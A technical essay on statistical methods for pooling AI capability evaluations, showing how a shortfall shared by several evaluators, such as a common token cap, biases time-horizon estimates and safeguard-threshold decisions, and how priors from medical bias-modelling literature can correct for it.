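Economists have a similar problem when they measure how efficiently firms turn inputs into output. A firm can fall short of the best achievable output but cannot exceed it. Stochastic frontier analysis, which economists have used since the 1970s, therefore splits each firm's error into a symmetric part for chance and a one-sided part for inefficiency. Economists often use a half-normal distribution for the one-sided part, the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero. With a scale of one doubling, it has a mean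 of 0.8 doublings and a standard deviation of 0.6.

The precedent supports the form of the term, but the method of estimating it does not carry over. Each firm has its own inefficiency, so the results from several hundred firms have a long tail on the low side, and economists infer the typical inefficiency from that tail. A shortfall that all evaluators share lowers every result by the same amount, so it creates no tail. A tail could reveal under-elicitation that differs between evaluators, which is part of bᵢ, but only with many more than six evaluators.

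The half-normal makes zero the most likely value, which fits poorly if experiments suggest a typical loss of about one doubling. A normal distribution with a positive mean, truncated at zero, would fit better. The half-normal also rules out shared errors that raise all the results, such as those from a leaked answer key or a reward hack that everyone misses. To allow for such errors, an analyst can add a second shared term centred on zero, or use an untruncated normal with a positive mean for the whole shared error. The untruncated normal is the simplest option and usually good enough, since the distribution's centre and width matter most.

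When the terms are one-sided, each added label raises the estimated horizon. Four labels centred on zero widen the interval without moving the estimate, but four half-normal labels, each with a scale of 0.5, add an expected total of 1.6 doublings. That triples the estimated horizon before there is evidence about any of them. The effect is easy to miss because each label looks modest on its own.

An analyst can catch this problem with a prior predictive check, by drawing values from the priors alone and looking at what they imply. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) recommends this step for AI evaluations in general. Here, the draws would show evaluators typically missing two thirds of the model's true horizon. An analyst who finds that implausible should use smaller scales or fewer labels.

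### When newer models lose more

An analyst often pools results for several AI models in order to follow a trend. Because newer models usually lose more from a fixed token cap, the budget term then needs to depend on the generation:

u_budget = u₀ + δ × g

Here g counts generations from the oldest model in the set, u₀ is the oldest model's loss, and δ is the extra loss with each generation. If every evaluator uses the same cap, δ is no better identified than u₀, because a steeper true trend with a positive δ gives the same results as a flatter trend with δ at zero. Leaving δ out of the model is the same as setting it to zero.

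An earlier study let the effect of a testing condition vary between models. Luettgau and colleagues analysed 11,650 attempts at GAIA tasks and estimated a separate effect of reasoning effort for each model at each level of difficulty. More effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at all three levels but helped o1 only on the easy and medium tasks, a difference that a single effect for both models would have hidden.

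The prior for δ should favour positive values but still allow zero or negative ones, because some benchmarks show no extra loss for newer models. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, uses a prior of this kind for a different purpose. Under that prior, each release in a model family is expected to improve on the last, and by more if more time has passed, but a release with worse scores can still be rated below its predecessor.

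### Token budgets and attempts that hit the cap

A budget label treats one million and two million tokens as two unrelated conditions. But a budget is a number, and the analyst can use it as one:

u_budget = β × log2(L*/Lᵢ)

Here Lᵢ is evaluator i's token cap, L* is the token budget the stated actor could afford, and β is the loss for each halving of the budget. AISI's cyber horizons rose from about 2 to 14 hours as the cap went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, which corresponds to a β of about 0.65. If evaluators use different caps, their results help to estimate β. The six invented evaluators all use the same cap, so β has to come from an outside experiment like AISI's. The formula assumes that each doubling of the budget adds the same amount. This no longer holds once a model stops improving, as models do early on HealthBench, so the analyst should then lower L* to the point where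 the curve levels off.

An analyst with records of individual attempts can include the cap in the statistical model. Suppose an AI would solve a task in a proportion q of attempts without the cap, and a proportion r of those successes would come before the cap is reached. The evaluator then records a success rate of q × r. If q is 80% and r is 50%, the recorded rate is 40%, which an analyst using an ordinary fit would take as the AI's ability.

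Statisticians call the attempts that hit the cap "censored", because the analyst knows only that any success would have taken more tokens than the cap allowed. Similarly, doctors who end a trial after five years know only that the surviving patients live longer than five years. Recording a cut-off attempt as a failure is roughly like recording those patients as having died on the last day of the trial.

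A model makes ten attempts at one task. Four succeed, three end in a wrong answer before reaching the token cap, and three hit the cap. Without the cap, the success rate would have been between 40% and 70%, depending on the three unfinished attempts. Counting those three as failures gives 40%. Dropping them gives 57%, which assumes they would have succeeded as often as the other seven. That is probably too high, since some attempts run long because the model is stuck.

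The successful attempts help to decide between these figures. If all four used less than a tenth of the tokens available, r is probably close to 100% and the unfinished attempts were probably stuck. If two of the four succeeded just before the cap, more attempts would probably have succeeded with a higher cap. A censored model quantifies this reasoning by fitting a curve, such as a log-normal, to the number of tokens that successes need.

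The part of the curve beyond the cap is still an assumption. Token counts below one million cannot show how many attempts would have succeeded at 30 million, so modelling the cut-off attempts correctly reduces the identification problem but does not remove it. AISI fits its cyber horizons to what it calls "token-censored success rates", with a separate horizon for each budget up to 50 million tokens, all within the range it tested. It is still developing ways to forecast performance at large budgets from cheaper runs.

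### Published models of AI evaluations

Researchers have built statistical models that combine large numbers of AI test results, but the equations in two of the main papers contain no term for an error that several evaluators share.

HiBayES is a hierarchical framework from Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. Its worked examples have terms for the AI model, subject, difficulty level, individual task and reasoning effort, but not for the evaluator. A separate evaluator term would have served no purpose, because the researchers ran all the tests themselves. With one evaluator, any shortfall it causes enters every result and becomes part of each AI model's estimated ability. The equations use half-normal distributions as priors for standard deviations, which cannot be negative, and not to represent one-sided losses.

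An analyst can add shared terms to HiBayES, and Luettgau and colleagues list comparing scaffolds and other testing conditions among its possible uses. AISI's accompanying software reads logs from Inspect, so it is most convenient for pooling results from evaluators who already share a toolkit, and a shared term matters most in that case.

HiBayES also includes a method for choosing between statistical models based on how well each would predict new data. On the GAIA attempts, this method favoured a model that included reasoning effort over one that didn't. But no test of predictions can determine the size of the shared shortfall in the six invented results, because the 2-hour and 8-hour explanations make identical predictions.

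The other framework is the basis of Epoch's capability index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks with one equation:

score = S(α × (C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and S is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. Epoch produced some of the scores with a consistent setup. The others came from outside sources, which generally did not use the same scaffold for every model on a benchmark. The equation does not distinguish between the two, although Ho and colleagues acknowledge that scores often depend heavily on the prompt, scaffold and computation.

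In such a model, a shared shortfall ends up in another term. If every test of one benchmark used too small a token budget, each AI model would perform as if its capability were C − u. Since C − u − D equals C − (D + u), the fit would make the benchmark look harder by u. If the shortfall affected every benchmark equally, the fit would not show it at all. Ho and colleagues point out that adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. They fix the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark, to zero.

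The shared shortfall is harmless for many purposes. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a price index for AI services on a similar capability scale and notes that the scale's arbitrary origin does not affect the index. Rankings do not depend on it either. The shortfall becomes a problem when someone converts the scale into an absolute quantity. Ho and colleagues do this by fitting capability scores to METR's time horizons, so if METR's testing conditions lowered those horizons, every converted figure would be too low as well. By their conversion, one doubling of the horizon equals about 0.19 capability units, and the ten best models at the time were all within about 0.2 units of one another.

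According to *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch's published index takes each model's best score on each benchmark. This reduces under-elicitation because when one evaluator uses a poor scaffold, another evaluator's higher score replaces the low one. It does not help if every evaluator stopped at the same cap, and it also favours scores that are high through luck or leaked answers.

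The Policy Lab's own model shows how much results can depend on an analyst's assumptions when data are thin. It rates AI models and groups of humans on four skills, but the average test-taker has only about six scores. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the same fit gave different answers. The researchers then required experts to do at least as well as generalists and expected newer releases to improve. With these assumptions, six of ten runs put the best AI models probably ahead of the average human on abstract puzzles, while the other four put them behind. Both sets of runs fit the scores equally well.

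### Fitting the model, and common mistakes

In outline, a program for the six invented evaluators looks like this:

```
theta ~ Normal(prior mean, prior sd)       # true horizon, log2 hours
tau   ~ HalfNormal(0.5)                    # spread of evaluator-specific errors

u_budget ~ ShortfallPrior(budget)          # one value, shared by all six
for each scaffold s:  u_scaffold[s] ~ ShortfallPrior(scaffold)
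for each prompt p:    u_prompt[p]   ~ ShortfallPrior(prompt)

for each evaluator i:
    b[i] ~ Normal(0, tau)
    expected = theta + b[i] - u_budget
                     - u_scaffold[scaffold of i]
                     - u_prompt[prompt of i]
    y[i] ~ Normal(expected, sigma[i])

plot each u before and after fitting
rerun with a wider and a narrower prior for u_budget
```

The last two lines are the ones to keep if time is short. With a very wide prior on theta, the curve for u_budget should look the same before and after fitting, because six results under one cap carry no information about it. If the curve has moved, the analyst should report that the prior on theta caused the shift. The usual technical checks do not help here, because a program can pass every convergence test that Luettgau and colleagues recommend and still give an answer that comes almost entirely from the prior.

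A model that stops at the line for b[i] treats the evaluators' errors as independent. Many analysts will be tempted to stop there because the standard hierarchical model provides one random effect per evaluator.

Adding a shared term with a prior centred on zero is a smaller mistake, but it still leaves the estimate too low. The labelled model of Mikhaeil and colleagues has zero-mean priors, which suit research where a method may err in either direction. For the six invented evaluators, such a prior would widen the interval but leave its centre at 2 hours. A half-normal prior with a scale of one doubling would move the centre to about 3.5 hours. An analyst who believes a tight cap lowers results should not use a prior that treats a gain as equally likely.

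Estimating ω_budget from the results is also a mistake. ω_budget is the standard deviation of u_budget, and the six results contain only one value of u_budget. The program will still print an estimate, but it will mostly reflect the prior on ω_budget.

The remaining mistake is to count one cause under two labels. The program above has no u_time because the scaffold and budget terms already cover most of the loss from a short testing window. With one-sided priors, counting that loss twice would raise the estimate and widen the interval. An analyst who treats cut-off attempts as censored and also keeps the full budget label makes the same mistake. An analyst can avoid this by asking, before adding a label, how that condition would lower a result if every other condition were already at the stated level of effort. For example, a team with the right budget and a well-tuned scaffold might still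 get a lower result because it had only six days and nobody had time to notice a broken task. The u_time term should cover only that remaining loss.

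## Setting the prior on the shared shortfall

When six evaluators use the same token cap, the analyst cannot tell from their results how much the cap lowered them, and so has to estimate the shared shortfall, u, from other sources. The prior on u needs a mean, which determines how far the pooled estimate moves, and a standard deviation, ω, which determines the variance floor. Medical statisticians who pool flawed trials need the same two numbers, which some get by questioning experts and others by measuring the same flaw's effect in earlier trials.

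### Asking experts

Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, set out a procedure for questioning experts. The analyst writes down the target question, then describes an idealised version of each study, which follows the same plan without any faults in how it was carried out. A checklist helps the analyst find where the actual study departed from its plan (internal bias) and where the plan itself differs from the target (external bias).

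Several assessors then work separately. For each bias, each assessor marks a range that they think is twice as likely to contain the true value as to miss it. The analyst treats this range as the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, which covers about two-thirds of a normal distribution. On the log2 scale, a range from 0.5 to 1.5 doublings gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Turner and colleagues asked for two-to-one odds instead of a 95% range because people tend to judge ranges better at lower levels of certainty.

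Their test case was an injection that stops pregnant women with Rhesus negative blood from forming antibodies that could harm a later baby. The UK body that advises on treatments had found 11 relevant studies but based its guidance mainly on two. Turner and colleagues pooled eight, and the paper's four authors acted as the assessors. Before adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.28, so the injection cut the odds of forming antibodies by 72%. Adjusting for bias moved the ratio to 0.25, a shift of just over 10%, and almost tripled the variance. The 95% interval widened from 0.17–0.46 to 0.11–0.56 but stayed below 1, so the treatment still clearly worked.

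The shift was small partly because some biases made the injection look more effective than it was, while others, such as false positive antibody tests, made it look less effective. The conditions that AI evaluators share mostly lower results, so their effects are less likely to cancel, and adjusting for them will usually move the estimate further.

After the adjustment, the studies' results no longer differed by more than chance would explain. Turner and colleagues treat the remaining differences as a measure of how well the assessors dealt with the biases. Like Cochran's Q, this measure cannot detect an error common to all eight studies.

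The calculation also treats each study's bias as independent of the others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that biases are probably positively correlated across trials, and that the studies should therefore count for less than their method allows. This matters a great deal for AI evaluators with the same token cap. Suppose the assessors expect the cap to cost one doubling, with a standard deviation of one. If the analyst gives each of the six invented evaluators an independent bias of this size, the pooled estimate has a standard error of 0.5 doublings. If all six share one bias, the standard error is 1.04. The estimate moves by the same amount either way, but treating a shared bias as independent makes the standard error about half what it should be with six evaluators, and about a quarter with 24.

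Assessors should therefore judge each shared condition once for the whole group. They can separately judge any condition specific to one evaluator, such as a software fault that affected only C.

### A panel for AI evaluations

For the six invented evaluators, the target is still the horizon that the stated actor could get the model to reach. The idealised version of A's test has no broken tasks, software faults or missed reward hacks, but it keeps the simple loop and the one-million-token cap, which A chose deliberately. Because of the cap, even this version would fall short of the target. Most of the shared shortfall is external bias in this sense, and an evaluator's quality checks will not find it if they only compare the test with its plan.

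A usable question for the panel could be, "If all six evaluators had used the budget the actor could afford and changed nothing else, by how many doublings would their average horizon have risen?" Asking how much the evaluators "underestimated the model" would be too vague, because one assessor might count the lack of fine-tuning and another might not.

The checklist that Turner and colleagues used also covers whether a bias depends on the size of the effect under study. A token cap's effect depends on capability, so assessors need to know the model's family and release date. But they should not see the six results. If an assessor judged the loss to be large because the results looked low, the analyst would be using them twice.

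The analyst can combine the answers by taking the median of the assessors' means and the median of their standard deviations. This gives the view of a typical assessor and limits the influence of any one extreme opinion. Where assessors truly disagree, Turner and colleagues recommend reporting a separate estimate for each. In the antibody example, the four separate odds ratios ranged from 0.25 to 0.31.

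They consider four or five assessors enough. Each study took an assessor about an hour, plus at least an hour of preparation, and one person needed at least three hours to complete the study's checklist. This is little time compared with an evaluation that takes one to two weeks.

However, experts are not especially good at telling which study is more biased. In *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases*, Turner, Rhodes and colleagues (2020) had experts compare pairs of trials that a statistical model had rated as the most and least biased of their group. Experts judged the two trials equally biased in 68% of the evaluations. When they did choose one, they agreed with the model 79% of the time on two types of flaw but only 59% and 56% on the other two, where guessing would have given 50%. The model's ratings were estimates too, so the experts may sometimes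 have been right when they disagreed. Still, this is a reason not to ask a panel whether B lost slightly more than E. The analyst mainly needs the average effect of a named condition, and the study did not test whether experts can judge that.

### Learning from past comparisons

*Models for potentially biased evidence in meta-analysis using empirically based priors* (Welton, Ades and colleagues, 2009) estimates bias from collections of published meta-analyses. When a meta-analysis contains both sound and flawed trials of the same treatment, the difference between their results is evidence of the flaw's effect. The model allows the bias to vary between trials within a meta-analysis and between meta-analyses.

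For AI evaluations, the equivalent of a meta-analysis is an experiment that tests the same models under a tight condition and a generous one. Let uₘ be the loss from the tight condition in experiment m:

uₘ ~ Normal(μ, φ²)

Here μ is the average loss over all such experiments and φ is its standard deviation from one experiment to the next. If s is the standard error of the estimate of μ, the prior for a new group of evaluators has mean μ and variance

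ω² = φ² + s²

Differences in the loss between evaluators within one group belong to τ, which averaging can reduce. Adding evaluators under the same condition does not reduce φ or s. Welton and colleagues found the same limit in trials at high risk of bias, which would probably add little precision "however numerous or large their size", unless information from sound trials was scarce. Information from sound AI evaluations usually is scarce. Six evaluators with a tight cap are worth pooling when nobody has tested the model with a generous cap, but they would add much less once somebody had.

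Welton and colleagues also found that single best values for the bias parameters gave nearly the same results as a full distribution over them. An analyst can therefore enter one mean and one standard deviation without changing the result much. The choice of model for the past data made more difference.

The prior should predict the gain for another model, so its standard deviation should combine the spread between models with the standard error of their average gain. Using s alone would be a common mistake. On FrontierMath, a larger token budget raised the scores of six models by 11.7 points on average, with a spread of 11.0. The standard error of that average is 11.0/√6, or 4.5 points, so the right standard deviation for the prior is √(11.0² + 4.5²), or 11.9. Turner and colleagues faced this problem in 2009, when published studies of bias gave intervals for the average effect but no measure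 of how much it varied between trials.

The empirical method also assumes that nothing known in advance marks the new case's bias as larger or smaller than in past cases. Medical researchers have many past trials to choose from, so they can make this assumption more plausible by selecting trials with similar outcomes. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis* (Rhodes, Savović and colleagues, 2019) used 866 trials from 64 meta-analyses. Only a handful of experiments have measured how a token budget changes an AI model's time horizon, and most of those come from one institute. That is too few to estimate φ well without some judgement.

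### Combining data and judgement

Rhodes and colleagues tried three ways of using both assessors' judgments and data on past biases. In the first, assessors gave a range for the new trial's bias without seeing the past data, and the researchers combined the two sources with Bayes's rule. In the second, assessors saw the distribution of past biases and marked their range on it. In the third and simplest, assessors picked which quarters of that distribution the new trial's bias might fall in.

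Twelve assessors applied these methods to trials from two meta-analyses. In the first, on preventing infection in newborns, the unadjusted odds ratio was 0.58. It became 0.78 with past data alone, 0.67 with opinion alone, and between 0.67 and 0.69 with the three combined methods. In the second, on antidepressants for people with physical illness, the unadjusted odds ratio was 2.56, and all five methods reduced it to between 2.24 and 2.30. The choice of method made little difference, except that past data alone produced a larger correction in the first meta-analysis.

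Seeing the past data made the assessors much more consistent with each other. Without it, only 16 to 19% of the variation in their estimates reflected differences between trials, and the rest came from differences between assessors. When they marked ranges on the past distribution, the share reflecting differences between trials rose to between 65 and 79%. The estimates did not necessarily become more accurate, because all the assessors had seen the same curve, and any error in it would have biased their estimates in the same direction, much as a common token cap biases evaluators' estimates.

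For AI evaluations, marking a range on the past distribution is probably the best of the three methods. Combining opinion and data by Bayes's rule treats them as separate evidence, but most experts on AI evaluation will already have read the few published budget experiments, so the analyst would count those experiments twice. Picking quarters of the distribution produced the narrowest priors in both meta-analyses, and it makes it hard for an assessor to say that a new model loses more than any earlier one did. An assessor who marks a range can extend it beyond the past data.

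### From a budget comparison to a prior

The following example is illustrative. It starts from measured effects, but several of its numbers are judgements that another analyst could reasonably change.

Three published comparisons give the effect of a larger token budget directly in time horizons. In two of them, both from AISI, a 20-fold increase in the budget added 2.6 and 2.8 doublings to the horizon on hacking tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the third, by Lyptus Research. Raising the budget of GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, from two million to ten million tokens increased its 50% horizon on hacking tasks from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, or 1.8 doublings. For each doubling of the budget, the horizon therefore grew by 0.60, 0.65 and 0.76 doublings, or about two thirds of a doubling on average.

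Suppose the stated actor would use eight million tokens per attempt, three doublings more than the one million that the six invented evaluators allowed. At the rate for hacking tasks, the expected loss from the cap would be two doublings. But suppose the evaluators tested software engineering, where METR found almost no gain from raising an eight-million-token cap. That result doesn't show what happens between one and eight million tokens, but it suggests that software tasks may respond less to larger budgets. The analyst therefore halves the expected loss to one doubling.

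The standard deviation has to cover the spread in the original comparisons and every way in which the new case differs from them:

| Source of uncertainty | Standard deviation (doublings) | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Spread and noise in the original comparisons | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A newer model | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Software engineering instead of hacking | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| A different scaffold | 0.3 | 0.09 |
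| Total | 1.0 | 0.99 |

The variances add if the four uncertainties are independent. The change of domain gets the largest value because the effect of the budget differs so much between benchmarks. A different scaffold adds uncertainty because AISI could not separate the scaffold's contribution to the gain on its hacking tasks from the model's.

The allowance for a newer model is harder to set because the loss is hard to measure in the strongest models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that without a cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates on its hacking tasks were too high to calculate a time horizon. The longest task took an expert only 12 hours. Measured losses therefore come mostly from models weak enough to fail some of the tasks, and the newest models may lose more. An analyst with good evidence that they do should raise the mean as well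 as the standard deviation.

The resulting prior has a mean of 1 doubling and a standard deviation of 1. In Turner and colleagues' terms, the analyst would give two-to-one odds that the loss, u, is between 0 and 2 doublings. The prior leaves a 16% chance that u is negative, which would mean the shared conditions raised the results.

As a rough check, the analyst can compare the prior's ratio of standard deviation to mean, which is 1, with ratios from published experiments. In the budget experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, the spread across models was 0.8 to 1.3 times the average gain on each of the five main benchmarks, so the prior's ratio is within that range. But those ratios reflect only differences between models with the same scaffold and benchmark, so a prior that must also cover a new domain may need to be wider.

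A mean of 1 may also be too low. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their techniques simple and describe the results as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit. On their hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the largest budget, 50 million tokens. The prior also doesn't separately account for the lack of fine-tuning, whose effect nobody has measured in a comparable way. On the other hand, a one-million-token cap creates a much smaller shortfall for an actor who would stop at two million tokens than for one who would use eight million.

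### Does the prior decide the answer?

With this prior, the central estimate for the six invented evaluators rises from 2 hours to 4. A critic could object that the evaluators measured 2 hours and the analyst's prior added the other 2. The prior is also open to abuse, since a developer that wants to avoid costly safeguards could choose a small mean for u, and a campaigner who wants them could choose a large one.

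The prior on u matters a great deal, as the objection says, but an analyst who omits u still sets one by assuming with certainty that the shortfall is exactly zero. Turner and colleagues (2020) describe making no adjustment as equivalent to an extremely strong opinion that the bias is zero. When six evaluators all stop at one million tokens, very few people who know the budget experiments would bet on a shortfall of exactly zero.

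This reply shows that zero is a poor prior, but not that a mean of 1 is a good one. Zero also has a practical advantage, since everyone who uses it gets the same answer and nobody can adjust it to suit a conclusion. The analyst should therefore report the unadjusted estimate alongside the others and fix the priors before seeing the results. For politically sensitive decisions, Turner and colleagues suggest that the interested parties approve the assessors in advance and that the analyst publish the checklists and a summary of the ranges. A developer who disputes the estimate can then identify the judgement it disagrees with and recalculate.

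The next table shows the estimate under four priors on the shared shortfall, assuming no prior information about the true horizon. The last column gives the probability that the model's horizon exceeds 4 hours, a possible threshold for a safeguard.

| Prior on u (mean, standard deviation) | Central estimate | Probability of exceeding 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No shortfall (0, 0) | 2 hours | Less than 0.1% |
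| Small (0.5, 0.5) | 2 hours 50 minutes | 19% |
| Main (1, 1) | 4 hours | 50% |
| Large (2, 1) | 8 hours | 83% |

A decision with a 4-hour threshold depends almost entirely on the prior, and the report should say so. If the threshold were 40 hours, the probability of exceeding it would be about 1% at most under any of the four priors, so the parties could agree on the decision without agreeing on the prior. Rhodes and colleagues point to a method by Phillippo and colleagues that finds the smallest bias that would change a conclusion. A panel that applies it first can avoid spending hours refining a prior when no plausible shortfall would change the decision.

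When comparing the distribution of u before and after fitting the model, the analyst should check its standard deviation as well as its mean. Suppose the trend in earlier models suggests a horizon of 4 hours, give or take half a doubling. After fitting, the mean of u stays at 1, but its standard deviation falls to 0.5. An analyst who checked only the mean would miss that the trend had halved the uncertainty.

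That narrowing is justified only if the trend is free of the same error. If evaluators tested the earlier models under similar caps, the trend might point to 2 hours instead of 4. The estimate of u would then fall from 1 doubling to 0.25, and the estimated horizon would be about 2 hours 17 minutes. The forecast would mostly cancel the term the analyst included for the shared shortfall, because the forecast contains the same shortfall.

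## Calculating and reporting how much precision is lost

The six invented evaluators reported an average 80% time horizon of 2 hours, or 1.0 in log2 hours. To calculate how precisely this average estimates the true horizon θ, the analyst can start with a flat prior on θ, which treats every value on the log scale as equally plausible. The precision then depends only on the six results and the prior on the shared shortfall.

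### The interval with and without the shared term

Without the shared term, the pooled estimate has a variance of 0.083 and a standard deviation of 0.29 doublings. Its 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, from 1 hour 21 minutes to 2 hours 58 minutes.

Now suppose the analyst uses the main prior from the budget comparisons, which has a mean of 1 doubling and a standard deviation ω of 1. The centre moves up by the mean, from 1.0 to 2.0, which is 4 hours. Adding ω² raises the variance from 0.083 to 1.083, making it 13 times as large. The standard deviation is then 1.04, so the interval extends 2.04 doublings each way, from 58 minutes to 16 hours 27 minutes.

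The correction has doubled the central estimate but lowered the bottom of the interval by 23 minutes. This is odd for a correction for under-elicitation, and it happens because the prior is a bell curve wide enough to leave a 16% chance that the shared conditions raised the results.

In the next table, the mean stays at 1 doubling and ω varies. The first row is for an analyst who knows the shortfall is exactly one doubling.

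| ω (doublings) | Standard deviation of the estimate | 95% interval around 4 hours | Factor each way | Effective number of evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 2 h 42 min to 5 h 55 min | 1.5 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 2 h 23 min to 6 h 43 min | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1 h 50 min to 8 h 46 min | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 58 min to 16 h 27 min | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.53 | 30 min to 31 h 52 min | 8.0 | 1.2 |

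The factor depends on ω and the centre on the mean, so a reader who prefers another mean can still use the table. For example, with a mean of 2 and an ω of 1, the centre is 8 hours and the interval again extends by a factor of 4.1 each way.

An ω of 0.25 reduces precision only slightly. At 0.5, the shared shortfall accounts for three quarters of the variance, and when ω is higher, the width of the interval depends almost entirely on how well the analyst knows the shortfall.

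### What more evaluators or more tasks would add

Suppose sixty evaluators had tested the model under the same conditions instead of six. With ω at 1, the variance would be 1 + 0.5/60, or 1.008, and the interval would run from 1 hour 1 minute to 15 hours 39 minutes. Measured in doublings, this interval is only 3.5% narrower than with six evaluators, and even an unlimited number could narrow it by only 3.9%. Without a shared shortfall, the 54 extra evaluations would have narrowed it by 68%.

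Larger test suites would not help much either. If each of the six evaluators had run enough tasks to eliminate its sampling error, the pooled interval would be 1.9% narrower. An evaluator's own published interval can still shrink a great deal. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) enlarged its suite by 34% and doubled the number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The larger suite measures more precisely how the model performs on such tasks under METR's testing conditions, but it does not reduce the uncertainty about how the model would have performed under other conditions.

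A similar ceiling appears in data on real AI agents. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 attempts on 22 benchmarks and estimated how much of the variation came from the model, the task, the scaffold and their combinations. They then calculated how reliably each benchmark ranks the underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found values from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding unlimited similar tasks would have raised this reliability by at most 0.097, because most of the remaining uncertainty came from testing so few scaffolds. Most of the benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had only two scaffolds.

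Their measure concerns rankings, so it leaves out any scaffold effect that lowers every model's score equally. That effect still applies in full to an absolute estimate like the 2-hour horizon.

### Two ways to count the loss

When ω is 1, the effective number of evaluators is 1.5/1.083, or about 1.4. The 1.5 is one evaluator's variance, including the uncertainty about the shortfall, so the comparison is with evaluators who each have their own shortfall, as uncertain as the real one.

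The six evaluators can also be compared with a single evaluator that tested the model at the full stated level of effort, with an adequate token budget and the other means available to the stated actor. That evaluator would have no shared shortfall, but its own systematic and sampling errors would still have a variance of 0.5. The pooled estimate from the six has a variance of 1.083, so its precision is 0.5/1.083, or 0.46, of that evaluator's. With an unlimited number of evaluators under the one-million-token cap, the figure would be exactly half.

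The two figures measure different things, and someone who reads only the first can be badly misled. As ω grows, the effective number approaches 1 but never falls below it, because six results are never worth less than one of the same kind, while the second figure approaches zero. With an ω of 3 doublings, the effective number would be 1.05, which a reader could take to mean one decent evaluation, but the six results would be worth only 0.06 of an evaluator without the shortfall. At an ω of 0.5 doublings, the two figures are 2.3 and 1.5, so the choice between them matters less.

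An analyst who wants to show what the second, third and sixth evaluators contributed should quote the effective number. The other figure is better for a reader deciding how much to trust the result or whether to pay for a test at full effort.

Turner and colleagues also had to explain the loss to people who do not think in variances. They converted their results into an "effective number of events", the number of women developing antibodies that an unbiased study would need to observe to give the same estimate with the same precision. The pooled evidence was equivalent to about 20 cases among treated women and 71 among untreated women before adjustment, and to 7 and 28 after adjustment for all biases. They compare ignoring bias to overcounting rare events. Their count is closer to the second measure than to the first because it refers to a study without bias, though it also depends on the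 size of the treatment effect.

The largest study in their set lost the most precision. Its standard error nearly doubled and its effective number of events fell to a quarter of the original, because its original error was so small that the added error was large by comparison. The most thorough of a group of AI evaluators would also lose the most precision. If its σ is 0.2 and the others' is 0.5, its variance before the analyst includes the shared shortfall is 0.29, against 0.5 for the others, so it appears 1.7 times as precise. Including the shortfall with an ω of 1 raises the variances to 1.29 and 1.5, which reduces the advantage to a factor of 1.2.

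### When the shortfall can only lower results

An analyst who rules out any shared condition that raises results can replace the bell curve with a half-normal prior. With a scale of 1.5 doublings, this prior has a mean of 1.2 doublings and a standard deviation of 0.9 doublings.

The distribution is lopsided, so the analyst can no longer calculate the interval by multiplying a standard deviation by 1.96. The easiest method is simulation. The analyst draws a value of u from the half-normal, adds it to 1.0, adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.29, and repeats this a hundred thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting sums are the ends of the interval.

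The mean of the draws is 2.2 in log2 hours, or about 4.6 hours. The interval runs from 1 hour 46 minutes to 21 hours 27 minutes, which is 1.4 doublings below the mean and 2.2 above. The median is 4 hours 5 minutes, half an hour below the mean, so the analyst has to say which one is the central estimate.

Both ends are higher than with the normal prior, and the lower end is now above the ordinary interval's 1 hour 21 minutes. This seems more natural for a correction for under-elicitation, but it is justified only if the shared conditions cannot have inflated the results.

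### A threshold of 8 hours

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once a model's 80% horizon exceeds 8 hours. The threshold is two doublings above the evaluators' average. The table gives the probability that the model has already passed it.

| Treatment of the shared shortfall | Central estimate | Probability of exceeding 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 2 h | About 2 in a trillion |
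| Interval widened only (mean 0, ω = 1) | 2 h | 2.7% |
| Estimate moved only (mean 1, ω = 0) | 4 h | 0.03% |
| Mean 1, ω = 0.5 | 4 h | 4% |
| Mean 1, ω = 1 | 4 h | 17% |
| Mean 1, ω = 1.5 | 4 h | 26% |
| Half-normal, scale 1.5 | 4 h 35 min | 19% |

The figure in the first row is calculated correctly but isn't credible, because the model that produced it leaves out mistakes shared by all the evaluators. The chance that all six made some shared mistake worth two doublings is clearly greater than 2 in a trillion.

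Making both corrections gives a probability of 17%, but making either one alone leaves it small. Moving the estimate to 4 hours brings it within one doubling of the threshold, which is still a large distance when the standard deviation is 0.29. Widening the interval makes large errors plausible, but an estimate of 2 hours would have to be off by two doublings to reach the threshold. An analyst who makes only one correction, and feels cautious for it, could be wrong by a factor of six or of several hundred, depending on which correction it was.

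Whether 17% is enough to act on depends on how bad each mistake would be. If missing a model above the threshold would be ten times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the developer should add them whenever the probability exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. It should therefore add them under the main prior but not under the prior with an ω of 0.5. The two sides would then rightly be arguing about how well anyone knows the effect of the token cap.

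More evaluations of the same kind would not settle the question. With sixty evaluators and the same average, the probability would be 16% instead of 17%, and the developer would make the same decision. Clemen and Winkler found more generally that when sources are dependent, the value of each further source can fall very rapidly, and even an unlimited number can be worth much less than knowing the truth.

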